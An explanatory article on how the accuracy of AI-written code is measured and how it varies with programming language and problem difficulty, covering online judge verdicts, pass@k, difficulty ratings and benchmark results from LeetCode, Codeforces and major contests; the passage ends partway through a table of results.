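# How the accuracy of AI-written code varies with programming language and problem difficulty

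## How a programming problem becomes an accuracy score

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write programs from a description in ordinary language. Researchers often measure this ability on algorithmic problems like those in programming contests and job interviews. Each problem takes a page or less to describe and can be solved with a self-contained program. A model's accuracy is the share of problems for which its program works. Accuracy depends on the model, the difficulty of the problems and the target language, which is the programming language the model must use. Models solve most easy problems and fewer hard ones, and the same model can score differently on the same problems in Python, Java, C++ or Rust.

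Here, code "works" if it produces the expected output on a set of test inputs. A website or program called an online judge runs the submitted code on those inputs, compares its output with the expected output, and returns a verdict without anyone needing to read the code.

### From the statement to the verdict

Theatre Square is problem 1A on the contest website Codeforces. The task is to find the least number of square flagstones, each *a* metres wide, that cover a rectangle of *n* by *m* metres. The stones may stick out over the edge but must stay whole. The input is one line with the three numbers, each up to 10⁹, according to the problem statement that the user chetanrns posted on a Codeforces blog. The solution takes one line of arithmetic, which divides *n* by *a* and rounds up, does the same with *m*, and multiplies the two results. For example, a 6 by 6 metre square needs two 4-metre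 stones along each side, so four in all.

A testing program puts such a problem to a model inside a prompt. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that covers twelve languages, built the prompt from an instruction to act as an expert programmer in the target language, the full problem statement with its sample inputs and outputs, and an empty code block that carries the language's name. Between a Python run and a Java run little changes except that name. The model then writes a complete program, which in Python can be as short as this:

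```python
n, m, a = map(int, input().split())
print(((n + a - 1) // a) * ((m + a - 1) // a))
```

The online judge Kattis describes its procedure in *How judging is done*. It compiles the program, runs it on the first test, checks whether it ran too long, crashed or used too much memory, and only then checks the output. Most of the tests are hidden, meaning that the solver does not see their inputs or expected outputs, and according to Kattis' *List of possible judgements* they are typically much larger than the samples in the problem statement. Ivanova and colleagues allowed 6 seconds per test and 4 gigabytes of memory. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, so a program that fails one test in fifty scores the same as one that fails all fifty.

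### A correct idea can still fail

The rounding-up formula is right, and a model that knows it can still lose the problem in at least four ways. Take this Java version:

```java
import java.util.Scanner;
public class Main {
  public static void main(String[] args) {
    Scanner in = new Scanner(System.in);
    int n = in.nextInt(), m = in.nextInt(), a = in.nextInt();
    System.out.println(((n + a - 1) / a) * ((m + a - 1) / a));
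  }
}
```

If the model leaves out the first line, which makes the input-reading tool `Scanner` available, the verdict is **compile error**. The code can't compile because `Scanner` is undefined, so no tests run.

With the first line in place, the program compiles and prints 4 for the small example. But the largest value a Java `int` can hold is 2,147,483,647, and for a square of 10⁹ by 10⁹ metres with stones of width 1, the answer is 10¹⁸. The multiplication overflows without warning, the program prints −1486618624, and the verdict is **wrong answer**. Declaring the numbers as `long`, a larger integer type, fixes this.

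A Python program might round up with the library function `math.ceil` and forget the line `import math`. It starts, reads the input and crashes when it reaches the function: **runtime error**. Finally, a program might lay the stones from one corner, row by row, and count them one at a time. The count is correct for any small square. At 10¹⁸ stones, even a billion stones a second would take about 32 years, and the judge returns **time limit exceeded**. (Many judges also have a separate verdict for programs that use too much memory.)

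Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) examined about 30 failed programs for each kind of failure in *PROBE*, a benchmark of 1,651 contest problems in five languages. Missing imports, integer overflow and brute-force loops were among the recurring causes. They also found that overflow leads to different verdicts in different languages. It cannot happen in plain Python arithmetic, because Python's integers grow as needed. Java and C++ programs usually continue with a wrong number, while Rust in debug mode stops the program, so the verdict is a runtime error instead of a wrong answer.

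An accuracy score mixes two abilities: working out how to solve a problem and writing a program that does it. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 83 contest problems, first with the statement alone and then with an expert's written explanation of the solution. With the explanation, GPT-5's score in C++ rose from 67.5% to 83.1%, and the average model's rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. Even then, GPT-5 failed about one problem in six, and the average model failed more than three in five.

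In the usual setup, the second part is harder for models than for people because a model has to submit its program without running it first. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) compared submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and human contestants on 125 problems. The model had 45 more submissions that compiled but failed the examples in the problem statement, which a human contestant would have run before submitting. When Nogueira and colleagues showed models their error and allowed two revisions, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average, mostly because compile errors disappeared.

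Which failing verdict a program receives depends partly on how results from several tests are recorded. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) ran each Python program on at most three public tests and recorded the worst result, ranking compile error as worst, then runtime error, time limit exceeded and wrong answer. Under that rule, a program that prints a wrong number on the first test and crashes on the second counts as a runtime error. A judge that stops at the first failure would record a wrong answer instead. The program fails either way, so the accuracy score is the same, but a breakdown of failures by type may differ.

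"Accepted" means only that the program passed the judge's tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an AI judging agent that looks for inputs on which accepted programs break. One program had passed all the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad, but the agent built an input that made it run 4 × 10¹⁰ loop steps, far past the time limit. A score from three public tests is therefore less reliable than one from a full contest test set, which gives wrong programs more chances to fail.

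### Compiled and interpreted, static and dynamic

Java is a compiled language, so a compiler translates the whole program before any of it runs. Python is an interpreted language, so an interpreter carries out the code as it goes. The interpreter checks the file's grammar first, and some test setups record a grammar mistake in Python as a compile error. But the interpreter doesn't check whether a name is defined until it runs the code that uses it, so a missing import can stop a Python program in the middle of a test, while the same mistake in Java stops the program before the first test.

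Languages also differ in how they handle types. Java has static typing, so each variable has a fixed type, such as `int`, and the compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Python has dynamic typing, so a variable can hold a number and later hold text, and a mismatch causes an error only when the program reaches the operation that uses the wrong type. C++, Rust and Go are also compiled and statically typed. Ruby and PHP resemble Python.

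Results for Qwen2.5 14B, a small general-purpose model that Nogueira and colleagues tested, show the effect on verdicts. In Java, 18% of its outcomes were compile errors and 9% were runtime errors, compared with 1% and 17% in Python. But the share of tests passed was nearly the same, at 35% in Java and 38% in Python. A stricter language can catch a faulty program earlier without making many more programs faulty, so a high rate of compile errors alone is weak evidence that a language lowers accuracy.

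### From verdicts to pass@1 and pass@k

Models generate text partly at random, so ten requests with the same prompt can produce ten different programs, some right and some wrong. The most common measure, pass@1, is the share of problems a model solves when it generates one answer for each. Because this share can vary between runs, many researchers repeat the whole test and average the results. Ivanova and colleagues used ten runs.

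A second measure, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of *k* answers to a problem is correct. The standard way to calculate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose a model writes *N* programs for one problem and *c* of them pass. Someone now picks *k* of the *N* at random. Write C(*N*, *k*) for the number of ways to make that pick. The picks that contain nothing but failures number C(*N* − *c*, *k*), so

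pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

and the benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over all its problems.

If 3 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of correct answers. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 21 of them include only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating 0.30 as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ would give 0.83, but Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased and gives results that are too low on average.

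The jump from 0.30 to 0.92 is for a single problem that the model solves only some of the time. The gain was smaller across whole benchmarks in tests by Nogueira and colleagues, where pass@5 typically exceeded pass@1 by no more than 0.12. This suggests that each model solved most problems either nearly every time or hardly ever. A high pass@5 is also useful only if somebody can tell which of the five programs is right. Pass@1 is the relevant score for a person who asks once and has no tests available.

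### Where the problems come from

Three websites supply many of the problems in this research. LeetCode offers practice for job interviews, with an emphasis on data structures and standard algorithms, and labels each problem easy, medium or hard. Codeforces and the Japanese site AtCoder run programming contests, and Codeforces gives each problem a numerical difficulty rating. All three sites accept answers in many languages, so problem writers try not to favour any of them. Ivanova and colleagues checked about 500 problems from these sites by hand and found none in which a feature of one language caused an inconsistency.

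On Codeforces and AtCoder, the solver usually writes a whole program that reads its input as text and prints its output, as in Theatre Square. LeetCode provides the first line of a function, and the solver fills in the rest. In that form, Theatre Square would be a function that receives *n*, *m* and *a* as numbers and returns the count.

The function form is awkward for comparing languages because each language needs its own starter code and test code. Ivanova and colleagues therefore converted LeetCode's problems to the read-and-print form. A list that LeetCode writes as `[3, 2, 2]` becomes a line of text, `3 2 2`, so the same tests work for all twelve languages. But every solution must now also convert text into numbers, which takes more code in some languages than in others. They found far more runtime errors in Java, C# and Go than in Python, and attributed this partly to input handling.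 Some of what looks like weaker problem-solving in those languages may therefore be difficulty reading the input.

### Why Python became the default

The habit of reporting coding scores for Python goes back at least to HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released in 2021. They had trained a model called Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so they tested it on 164 small Python problems in the function form, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published problems, which a model could have seen in training. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer per problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. GPT-3, a general language model without the extra training on code, solved none.

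Later benchmarks also used Python. LiveCodeBench, which collects new problems from LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder and sorts them by release date, became a standard test of coding ability and evaluates only Python. This is partly for convenience, since a HumanEval-style test is often one line in Python but several in Java, and someone has to rewrite it for each additional language.

In a typical current result, Ivanova and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, had a pass@1 of 71.1% in Python at its medium reasoning setting, on problems published between February and May 2025. How much would that figure change if the problems were harder, or if the answers had to be in Rust or Scala? And what can a reader infer from the 71.1% alone about the next problem, in any language?

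## What the labels easy, medium and hard measure

Measuring how much scores fall on harder problems requires first sorting the problems by difficulty. Some benchmarks copy a website's label. Others rely on ratings calculated from contest results, on votes or counts of attempts, or on measurements of the code in known solutions. These methods measure different things, so a problem labeled "hard" in one benchmark may be "medium" or even "easy" in another.

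### LeetCode's three levels

Benchmark builders usually keep the labels that LeetCode assigns to its problems. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a test of openly available models, used 715 easy, 1,368 medium and 624 hard problems from the site. About half of these problems are labeled "medium", and the label doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones.

The site's acceptance rate, the share of human submissions that the judge accepts, gives a finer measure of difficulty. In that set it averaged 57.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. But the rate also depends on who attempts each problem, so a hard problem that only experienced programmers try can have a higher rate than an easy one that attracts beginners.

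Most problems that LeetCode labels "Hard" are no longer difficult for the strongest current models. In *PerfArena* (2026), nine leading models each had between 92% and 99% of their answers to these problems accepted.

### How Codeforces calculates a rating

Codeforces places people and problems on the same scale. A contestant's rating rises and falls with contest results, as a chess player's does. MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, explained in the post that introduced problem ratings that a contestant whose rating equals the problem's should solve it about half the time in a typical round. The general rule is the Elo formula from chess:

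P = 1 / (1 + 10^((problem rating − solver rating) / 400))

With equal ratings the exponent is 0, so P = 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. For a contestant rated 1600 and a problem rated 2000, the exponent is 400/400 = 1, so P = 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the contestant is rated 2000 and the problem 1600, P is about 91%. Each 400-point change in the rating difference changes the odds by a factor of ten.

A new problem has no rating, so it has to be calculated from the contest results. Before the site published its own ratings, chenmark (2016), in *Rating the Difficulty of Codeforces Problems*, described doing this by choosing the rating at which the expected number of solvers equals the actual number. Suppose ten contestants, all rated 2000, attempt a problem. If five solve it, its rating is 2000. If seven solve it, P must be 0.7, which puts the problem 400 × log₁₀(7/3), or about 147 points, below the contestants,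 at 1853. If nine solve it, the rating is 1618. When the contestants have different ratings, the problem's rating must make their individual chances of solving it add up to the number who did.

Such a rating reflects what a particular group of people managed within a few hours, so it depends on more than the problem's intrinsic difficulty. As chenmark noted, contestants are more likely to attempt the early problems in a set than the late ones. One commenter under the founder's post said that "Monsters and Potions", a team-contest problem rated 2500, deserved about 1500, and that few teams had solved it because nobody wanted to read the long statement. In *Setting problem difficulties*, tem_shett (2020) objected to a rating of 2600 for the last problem of a Division 3 round, which is meant for weaker contestants. People rated 2600 had entered unofficially and finished the whole set in about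 an hour.

Even so, a rating tells a reader more than a one-word label, because the formula turns it into a probability for a given person.

### Votes, attempts and the length of the code

Problems from official olympiad and university contests often have no difficulty ratings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 such problems for *OJBench* and labelled them by two methods. For the 159 problems from China's National Olympiad in Informatics, they used difficulty levels from Luogu, an online judge where, they say, only contestants who had solved a problem voted on its difficulty. Levels 2 and 3 became easy, 4 and 5 medium, and 6 and 7 hard. These levels may not come from votes, though. Years earlier, a commenter under MikeMirzayanov's post wrote that Luogu had dropped voting because it was too inaccurate, and that uploaders and administrators now set the levels. If so, these labels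 resemble LeetCode's.

The other 73 problems come from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams. For these, Wang and colleagues calculated a score from the contest standings:

score = (accepted submissions / all submissions) × (teams that tried the problem / all teams)

A problem is labeled easy if its score is 0.4 or more, hard if it is 0.1 or less, and medium otherwise. The score includes the second fraction because teams judge a problem before they try it, so a problem that most teams avoid probably looked difficult.

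If 100 teams enter, 60 try a problem, and 50 of them solve it with a total of 150 submissions, the score is 50/150 × 60/100 = 0.20, which is medium. If the same teams had made only 60 submissions, the score would be 0.50 and the problem would be easy, even though the same number of teams solved it. The score therefore partly measures how many failed submissions teams make, and a simple problem with a tricky special case can look harder than it is.

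The collection that Nogueira and colleagues drew on for PROBE had no difficulty labels, so they based difficulty on correct Python solutions rather than human results. For each solution, they measured the number of lines, the number of independent paths through the program (its cyclomatic complexity), and an estimate of programming effort. They averaged each measure over all the correct solutions to a problem and rescaled the three so that each counted equally. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the problems into five groups with similar values. The most difficult group had only seven problems, so they merged it with the next one, leaving four levels with 796, 520, 261 and 74 problems.

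Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which is based on code length and branching, measures how complicated a solution is to write, which may differ from how difficult it is to find. In "Colouring Game", an example problem in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, two players take turns repainting cells in a row, and the task is to work out who wins. The solver has to notice that, for long rows, a table of game values repeats every 34 entries, but the whole program then takes fewer than twenty lines. The method would probably rank it among the simpler problems. In defence of their levels, Nogueira and colleagues point out that accuracy fell steadily from one level to the next across models and languages. This shows that the levels capture something that affects accuracy, though perhaps only the difficulty of writing longer programs without a mistake.

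### Where the lines fall

Even benchmarks that use the same Codeforces ratings divide them at very different points. In *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the easiest "hard" problems are rated 1100 and the hardest 1300. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, a 2026 study of 315 Codeforces problems, the easiest hard problems are rated 2000. *LiveCodeBench Pro* starts its hard tier above 3000, so its easiest hard problems are rated 3100, because Codeforces rounds problem ratings to the nearest hundred. The last column of the table applies the Elo formula to a contestant rated 1500, who is better than about four in five people on the site.

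| Source of the tiers | Easy | Medium | Hard | Chance that a 1500-rated contestant solves the easiest "hard" problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, by Jain and colleagues (Codeforces problems only) | 800 | above 800, up to 1000 | above 1000, up to 1300 | 91% |
| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | 800–1400 | 1401–1900 | 1901–3500 | 5% |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | up to 2000 | above 2000, up to 3000 | above 3000 | 0.01% |

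Codeforces rated Theatre Square, the flagstone problem, 1300 when it introduced problem ratings, and a commenter at the time thought that was too high. A 1300 problem is hard by LiveCodeBench's cut-offs but easy in the other two schemes.

Some benchmarks base their difficulty labels on what models can solve, and others on what people can solve. Jain and colleagues chose their problems with the models of 2024 in mind. GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, and nearly every model scored close to zero on most contest problems, so the team left out problems that were probably too difficult for even the best models. "Hard" meant the more difficult of the remaining problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* bases its labels on human contestants. A world-class contestant typically solves an easy problem in about 15 minutes, and more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve a hard one.

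The cut-offs in the 315-problem study follow the ranks and divisions that Codeforces uses for its members. That makes them easy to justify, but the top tier is very wide, running from problems at the level of a strong amateur, in the top 2% or 3% of contestants, to the most difficult on the site. Someone with an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000 has about one chance in 5,600 of solving one rated 3500, and both count as "hard". *code_transformed* (2025), a study of how language models influence the code people write, divides Codeforces ratings into four numbered bands and has the same weakness, because its last band covers everything from 2000 up.

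LiveCodeBench also mixes scales. Only 9 of its first 511 problems came from Codeforces. Another 235 came from LeetCode, with the site's own labels, and 267 came from AtCoder's beginner contests, where problems have numbers on a separate scale. On that scale, problems below 200 are easy, those from 200 to just under 400 are medium, and those from 400 to 500 are hard. The original hard tier held 77 problems from AtCoder, 43 from LeetCode and 3 from Codeforces, and the three groups are not necessarily equally difficult. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used a later, larger version with 322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard problems.

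When two benchmarks don't share a difficulty scale, the same model's results on both allow a rough comparison. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41.5% of LiveCodeBench's hard problems, compared with 61.7% of OJBench's medium problems and 9.5% of its hard ones. The two other models they compared ranked the three sets in the same order. LiveCodeBench's hard problems therefore seem to fall between OJBench's medium and hard problems in difficulty.

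### Are the same problems hard for people and for models?

All these labels except PROBE's are based on human judgement or human results. To check them against models, researchers need a measure of difficulty based on model results. The simplest is the share of models that fail a problem, but this counts a success by the weakest model the same as one by the strongest.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, takes the difference into account. It starts from a table of which model solved which problem. Each model *j* receives an ability θⱼ, and each problem *i* receives a difficulty *b*ᵢ and a discrimination *a*ᵢ. In a common version, the chance of success is

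P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(θⱼ − *b*ᵢ))),

and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the results in the table. If *a* has the same value for every problem, this is the Codeforces formula in different units. So a Codeforces rating is already a difficulty of this kind, with human contestants in place of models.

Discrimination (*a*) describes how sharply a problem separates strong solvers from weak ones. With *a* = 3, a model one unit above the problem's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 5% of the time. With *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. The Codeforces user greateric suggested publishing a similar number beside each problem's rating, because some problems are "hit or miss" while others are "standard".

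In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) applied item response theory to short programming tasks from two benchmarks, one of them an extended HumanEval. They suspected that a model's result on a single prompt depends as much on the wording as on the task, so they had GPT-4 write 18 prompts for each task, with different phrasings and three levels of detail. Five models answered every prompt, and human programmers rated the tasks on a six-point scale.

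Two of the tasks show how much the measures can differ. One was to write a function that produces a database query for people in a given age range. All five models solved it from the original prompt, which included an example that nearly contained the answer. Without the example, the models had much less help, and the task's difficulty came out at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other task was to check whether a list is sorted and contains no number more than twice. All five models failed it with the original prompt, which worded the rule about duplicates awkwardly, but its difficulty across the 18 prompts was only 0.17. The programmers rated the query task 3 out of 6 and the sorting task 4, the reverse of the order given by the models' difficulty scores.

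Tambon and colleagues concluded that human ratings of a task's difficulty should not be used as a proxy for its difficulty to models. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from GPT-3.5 and four models with about 7 billion parameters each, all far weaker than current systems, on tasks much simpler than contest problems. They also found that the models wrote more conditional statements for harder tasks, regardless of code length, which gives some support to PROBE's method.

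*RIDE* (2025) made a larger comparison, in mathematics, between human difficulty ratings from the competition website Art of Problem Solving and the average accuracy of language models. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as the human rating rises and 0 would mean no relation. Human ratings therefore help predict accuracy, but they leave much of the variation between problems unexplained. The relation may be different for code.

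Models contain information about what people find hard. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tested whether a linear formula could predict difficulty from the numbers inside a model as it reads a problem. For Codeforces problems, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. For school mathematics problems, where difficulty scores were based on other models' attempts, the best correlation was 0.58, although the different subject and the noise in those scores could account for part of the gap. Even when a model contains this information, it may not report difficulty accurately. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o named the correct LeetCode label for only 37.75% of 1,825 problems, little better than a random choice among three, and it tended to rate hard problems too low. A conventional statistical model that used numerical features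 of the problems reached 86%.

Part of the mismatch between people and models comes from the type of problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* tagged each problem by topic and calculated a separate rating for each model on each topic. Human contestants performed fairly evenly across topics, but models did not. OpenAI's o4-mini-high rated above 2400, the threshold for grandmaster, on dynamic programming, combinatorics and segment trees (a standard data structure). On interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge, its rating was only about 1500. A problem's rating could therefore be badly misleading for this model if the topic isn't given. By the Elo formula, a solver rated 2400 has a 91% chance of solving a problem rated 2000, while a solver rated 1500 has a 5% chance.

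The topics models did well on were also among those people find hardest. Segment-tree problems in the set had an average rating of 2629 and dynamic programming problems 2431, compared with 1713 for problems that require careful casework, which every model struggled with. A tier of highly rated problems may therefore contain more of what models do well, which would make the step from medium to hard look smaller than it is. These results are from early 2025, and models may now struggle with different topics. In *PerfArena*, every model had its lowest acceptance rate on number theory (tied with another topic for one model), but the set had only three number theory problems.

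*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* removed most of this effect by using exactly 15 problems for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty tiers. Within each topic, the accuracy of both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fell from easy to medium and from medium to hard. Difficulty for models also rises with the time people need. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that each doubling of human completion time adds about the same amount of difficulty for models. Human labels can therefore rank groups of problems by difficulty, especially within one topic, but they predict the difficulty of any single problem much less reliably.

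## How accuracy falls from easy to hard problems

Li and Krishnamachari (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 Efficiency in Solving Coding Problems of Different Complexity Levels*, gave 1,475 LeetCode problems to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. It solved 92% of the easy problems, 79% of the medium ones and 51% of the hard ones. Each prompt contained the problem description, two or three examples and the opening lines of a Python function. The model had one attempt per problem, and its program had to pass all of LeetCode's tests, between 10 and 100 for each problem.

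The size of the drop depends on which problems are labelled easy or hard. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 600 Python problems from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, with 200 at each of three levels. It solved 56% of the "introductory" problems, 25% of the "interview" problems and 8.5% of the "competition" problems, compared with half of the hardest problems in the collection discussed above. *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaves out LeetCode on the grounds that its problems are easier and more likely to be in training data, and either reason could explain the gap.

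### Better prompts, a stronger model and other languages

Li and Krishnamachari then looked for ways to raise these scores. From each level they took 10 problems that GPT-3.5 had solved and 20 that it had failed, choosing the failures in which its program had passed the fewest tests. The table shows how much each change increased the number of tests passed, a measure that, unlike the number of problems solved, gives credit for partly correct programs.

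| Change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an outline before the program | 29% | 19% | 14% |
| Show the model a test that its first program failed | 38% | 60% | 45% |
| Use GPT-4 | 33% | 58% | 52% |
| Use Claude 3 Sonnet | 36% | 48% | 26% |
| Use Gemini 1.0 Pro | 34% | 17% | 6% |

Asking for an outline helped most on easy problems. On hard problems, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 produced more than three times the gain of asking for an outline, so the choice of model mattered much more there than the wording of the request. All these gains are probably overstated. GPT-3.5's answers vary from one request to the next, so a problem chosen because one answer failed will often go better on a second try with the same prompt. Li and Krishnamachari compared the new answers with the original failures but did not retry the original prompt as a control.

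Li and Krishnamachari also tested GPT-3.5 in five other languages, using 10 problems it had solved in Python and 10 it had failed. In Java it solved 7 of the first group and 3 of the second, and in C++ it solved 5 and 4. It solved none of the 20 in Elixir, Erlang or Racket. Li and Krishnamachari concluded that Python was the model's strongest language, but the totals are 10 out of 20 in Python, 10 in Java and 9 in C++. In a second Python run, the model would probably also have failed some of the first group and solved some of the second, just as it did in Java and C++. The test is fair evidence that GPT-3.5 was weak in the three rarer languages, but it doesn't show a gap between the three common ones.

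### Contest problems

On contest problems, accuracy can fall to zero. *LiveCodeBench Pro* collected 584 problems from Codeforces and from school and university olympiads, copying each one during its contest, before any solution was online. In June 2025 it reported results for 20 models, which answered in C++ and could not run their code. None of them solved a hard problem. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70.4% and 25.4%, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 9.9% of the easy problems and none of the medium ones. Every easy and medium score is a multiple of 1/71, which suggests that each of these tiers had 71 scored problems and that one problem changes a score by 1.4 percentage points.

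The Elo formula helps explain why the fall is so abrupt. A solver's chance of success drops from 91% on problems rated 400 points below its own rating to 9% on problems rated 400 points above it. The team gave o4-mini-high a rating of 2116, which only 1.5% of human contestants exceed. At that rating, the chance of solving a problem rated 3100, the easiest in the hard tier, is about one in 290. A score of zero is therefore expected, and it doesn't show whether a model is close to solving such problems or far from it.

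Accuracy depends on the type of problem as well as its difficulty rating. Models did best on problems that can be solved with a known technique or an orderly derivation. Most models had ratings below 1500 on problems that require noticing one hidden fact and then writing a short program. Raw pass rates can hide such differences because some types include harder problems. o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that use "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and only 37% of those that use segment trees. But the segment-tree problems had an average difficulty rating of 2629, against 1777 for the two-pointer problems. After adjusting for difficulty, the model's rating was 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

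*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, the June 2026 study of 315 Codeforces problems, found a similar fall at lower ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved 91.4% of the easy problems (rated 800 to 1400), 70.5% of the medium ones (up to 1900) and 28.6% of the hard ones. GPT-4o solved 61.9%, 39.0% and 9.5%.

The scores on this test are probably too high, for two reasons. Each program was run on at most three public tests, and only one of the 630 programs ran out of time, which suggests that the tests were too small to expose slow code. The problems were also older than both models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen solutions to them.

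The prompt and the length limit also made the scores too low. The prompt asked for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof before the program, but the whole answer was limited to 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and some of Claude's answers were cut off. Claude had 31 compile errors with this prompt, compared with 9 with a prompt that asked only for code. If all 31 programs had been correct, its overall score would have been 73.3% instead of 63.5%. GPT-4o's overall score was 36.8% with the planning prompt and 46.0% with the code-only prompt. The scores by tier are for the planning prompt only.

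GPT-4o's results in the two tests show how much such conditions matter. The easy tier of *LiveCodeBench Pro* includes problems rated up to 2000, so it covers almost the same range as the easy and medium tiers of the 315-problem study combined. GPT-4o solved about 50% of the problems in those two tiers, but 9.9% in *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s easy tier. *LiveCodeBench Pro* had newer problems, complete test sets and answers in C++ instead of Python, and it may have had more problems near the top of the range. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

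| Test | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, Li and Krishnamachari | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 79% | 51% |
| Mixed sites, Dou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 56.0% | 25.0% | 8.5% |
| Mixed sites, Dou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 72.0% | 46.5% | 36.0% |
| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 39.0% | 9.5% |
| *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.4% | 70.5% | 28.6% |
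| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |

### Where the strongest models stand in late 2026

The best systems now solve problems that almost no human contestants can solve. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last one, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission.

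In 2026 an AI system also beat the best human at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran a specially trained NVIDIA model on the problems before their public release, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The top contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

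The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 were harder still. An OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm contest and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in that division, as Understanding AI noted in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

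The system still took longer on harder problems. It solved A, B and C in under an hour but needed about three hours for D and longer for E. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. The order of difficulty was different for people, as none of the 12 human finalists solved C or E but at least one solved D.

These systems could make many attempts at each problem. Even strong models score lower when they get only one. Ficek and colleagues tested openly available models on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC finals, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 69.6%, or about eight, with one answer per problem. On *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best single-answer score was 83.8%, by GLM 5.2. That score covers all three tiers, and the benchmark's problems had an average rating of 1827 in 2025, well inside the easy tier, so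 a model could score above 80% and still fail many of the hard ones.

As models have improved, the point at which their accuracy drops sharply has moved to harder problems. By the Elo formula, a solver rated 1300 has a 2% chance of solving a problem rated 2000, compared with 15% for a solver rated 1700, 64% at 2100 and 95% at 2500. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o was rated 592, below the easiest problems on Codeforces, and o4-mini-high was rated about 1,500 points higher. GPT-3.5 failed half of LeetCode's hard problems, but the leading models in *PerfArena* are not much less accurate on them than on easier ones.

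Training on contest problems can produce a similar jump in a small model. Ficek and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano on 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, which raised its score on *LiveCodeBench Pro* from 17.6% to 70.7%. Further training that rewarded the model for programs that passed their tests added only about one percentage point.

### Finding the method and writing the program

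Accuracy could fall on harder problems because they need cleverer methods or because they usually need longer programs. Hadhoud and colleagues separated these two causes by testing models with and without an editorial, which is an expert's written explanation of the solution. They also tested each model with an editorial it had written itself. They took the problems from university contests and split each contest into thirds by difficulty, measured by the share of human teams that solved each problem. Their main results are for C++, in which models generally did better than in Python.

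| Model | Help | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | None | 41.3% | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| | Own editorial | 43.1% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| | Expert's editorial | 59.9% | 39.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 92.3% | 75.0% | 37.9% |
| | Own editorial | 88.5% | 75.0% | 44.8% |
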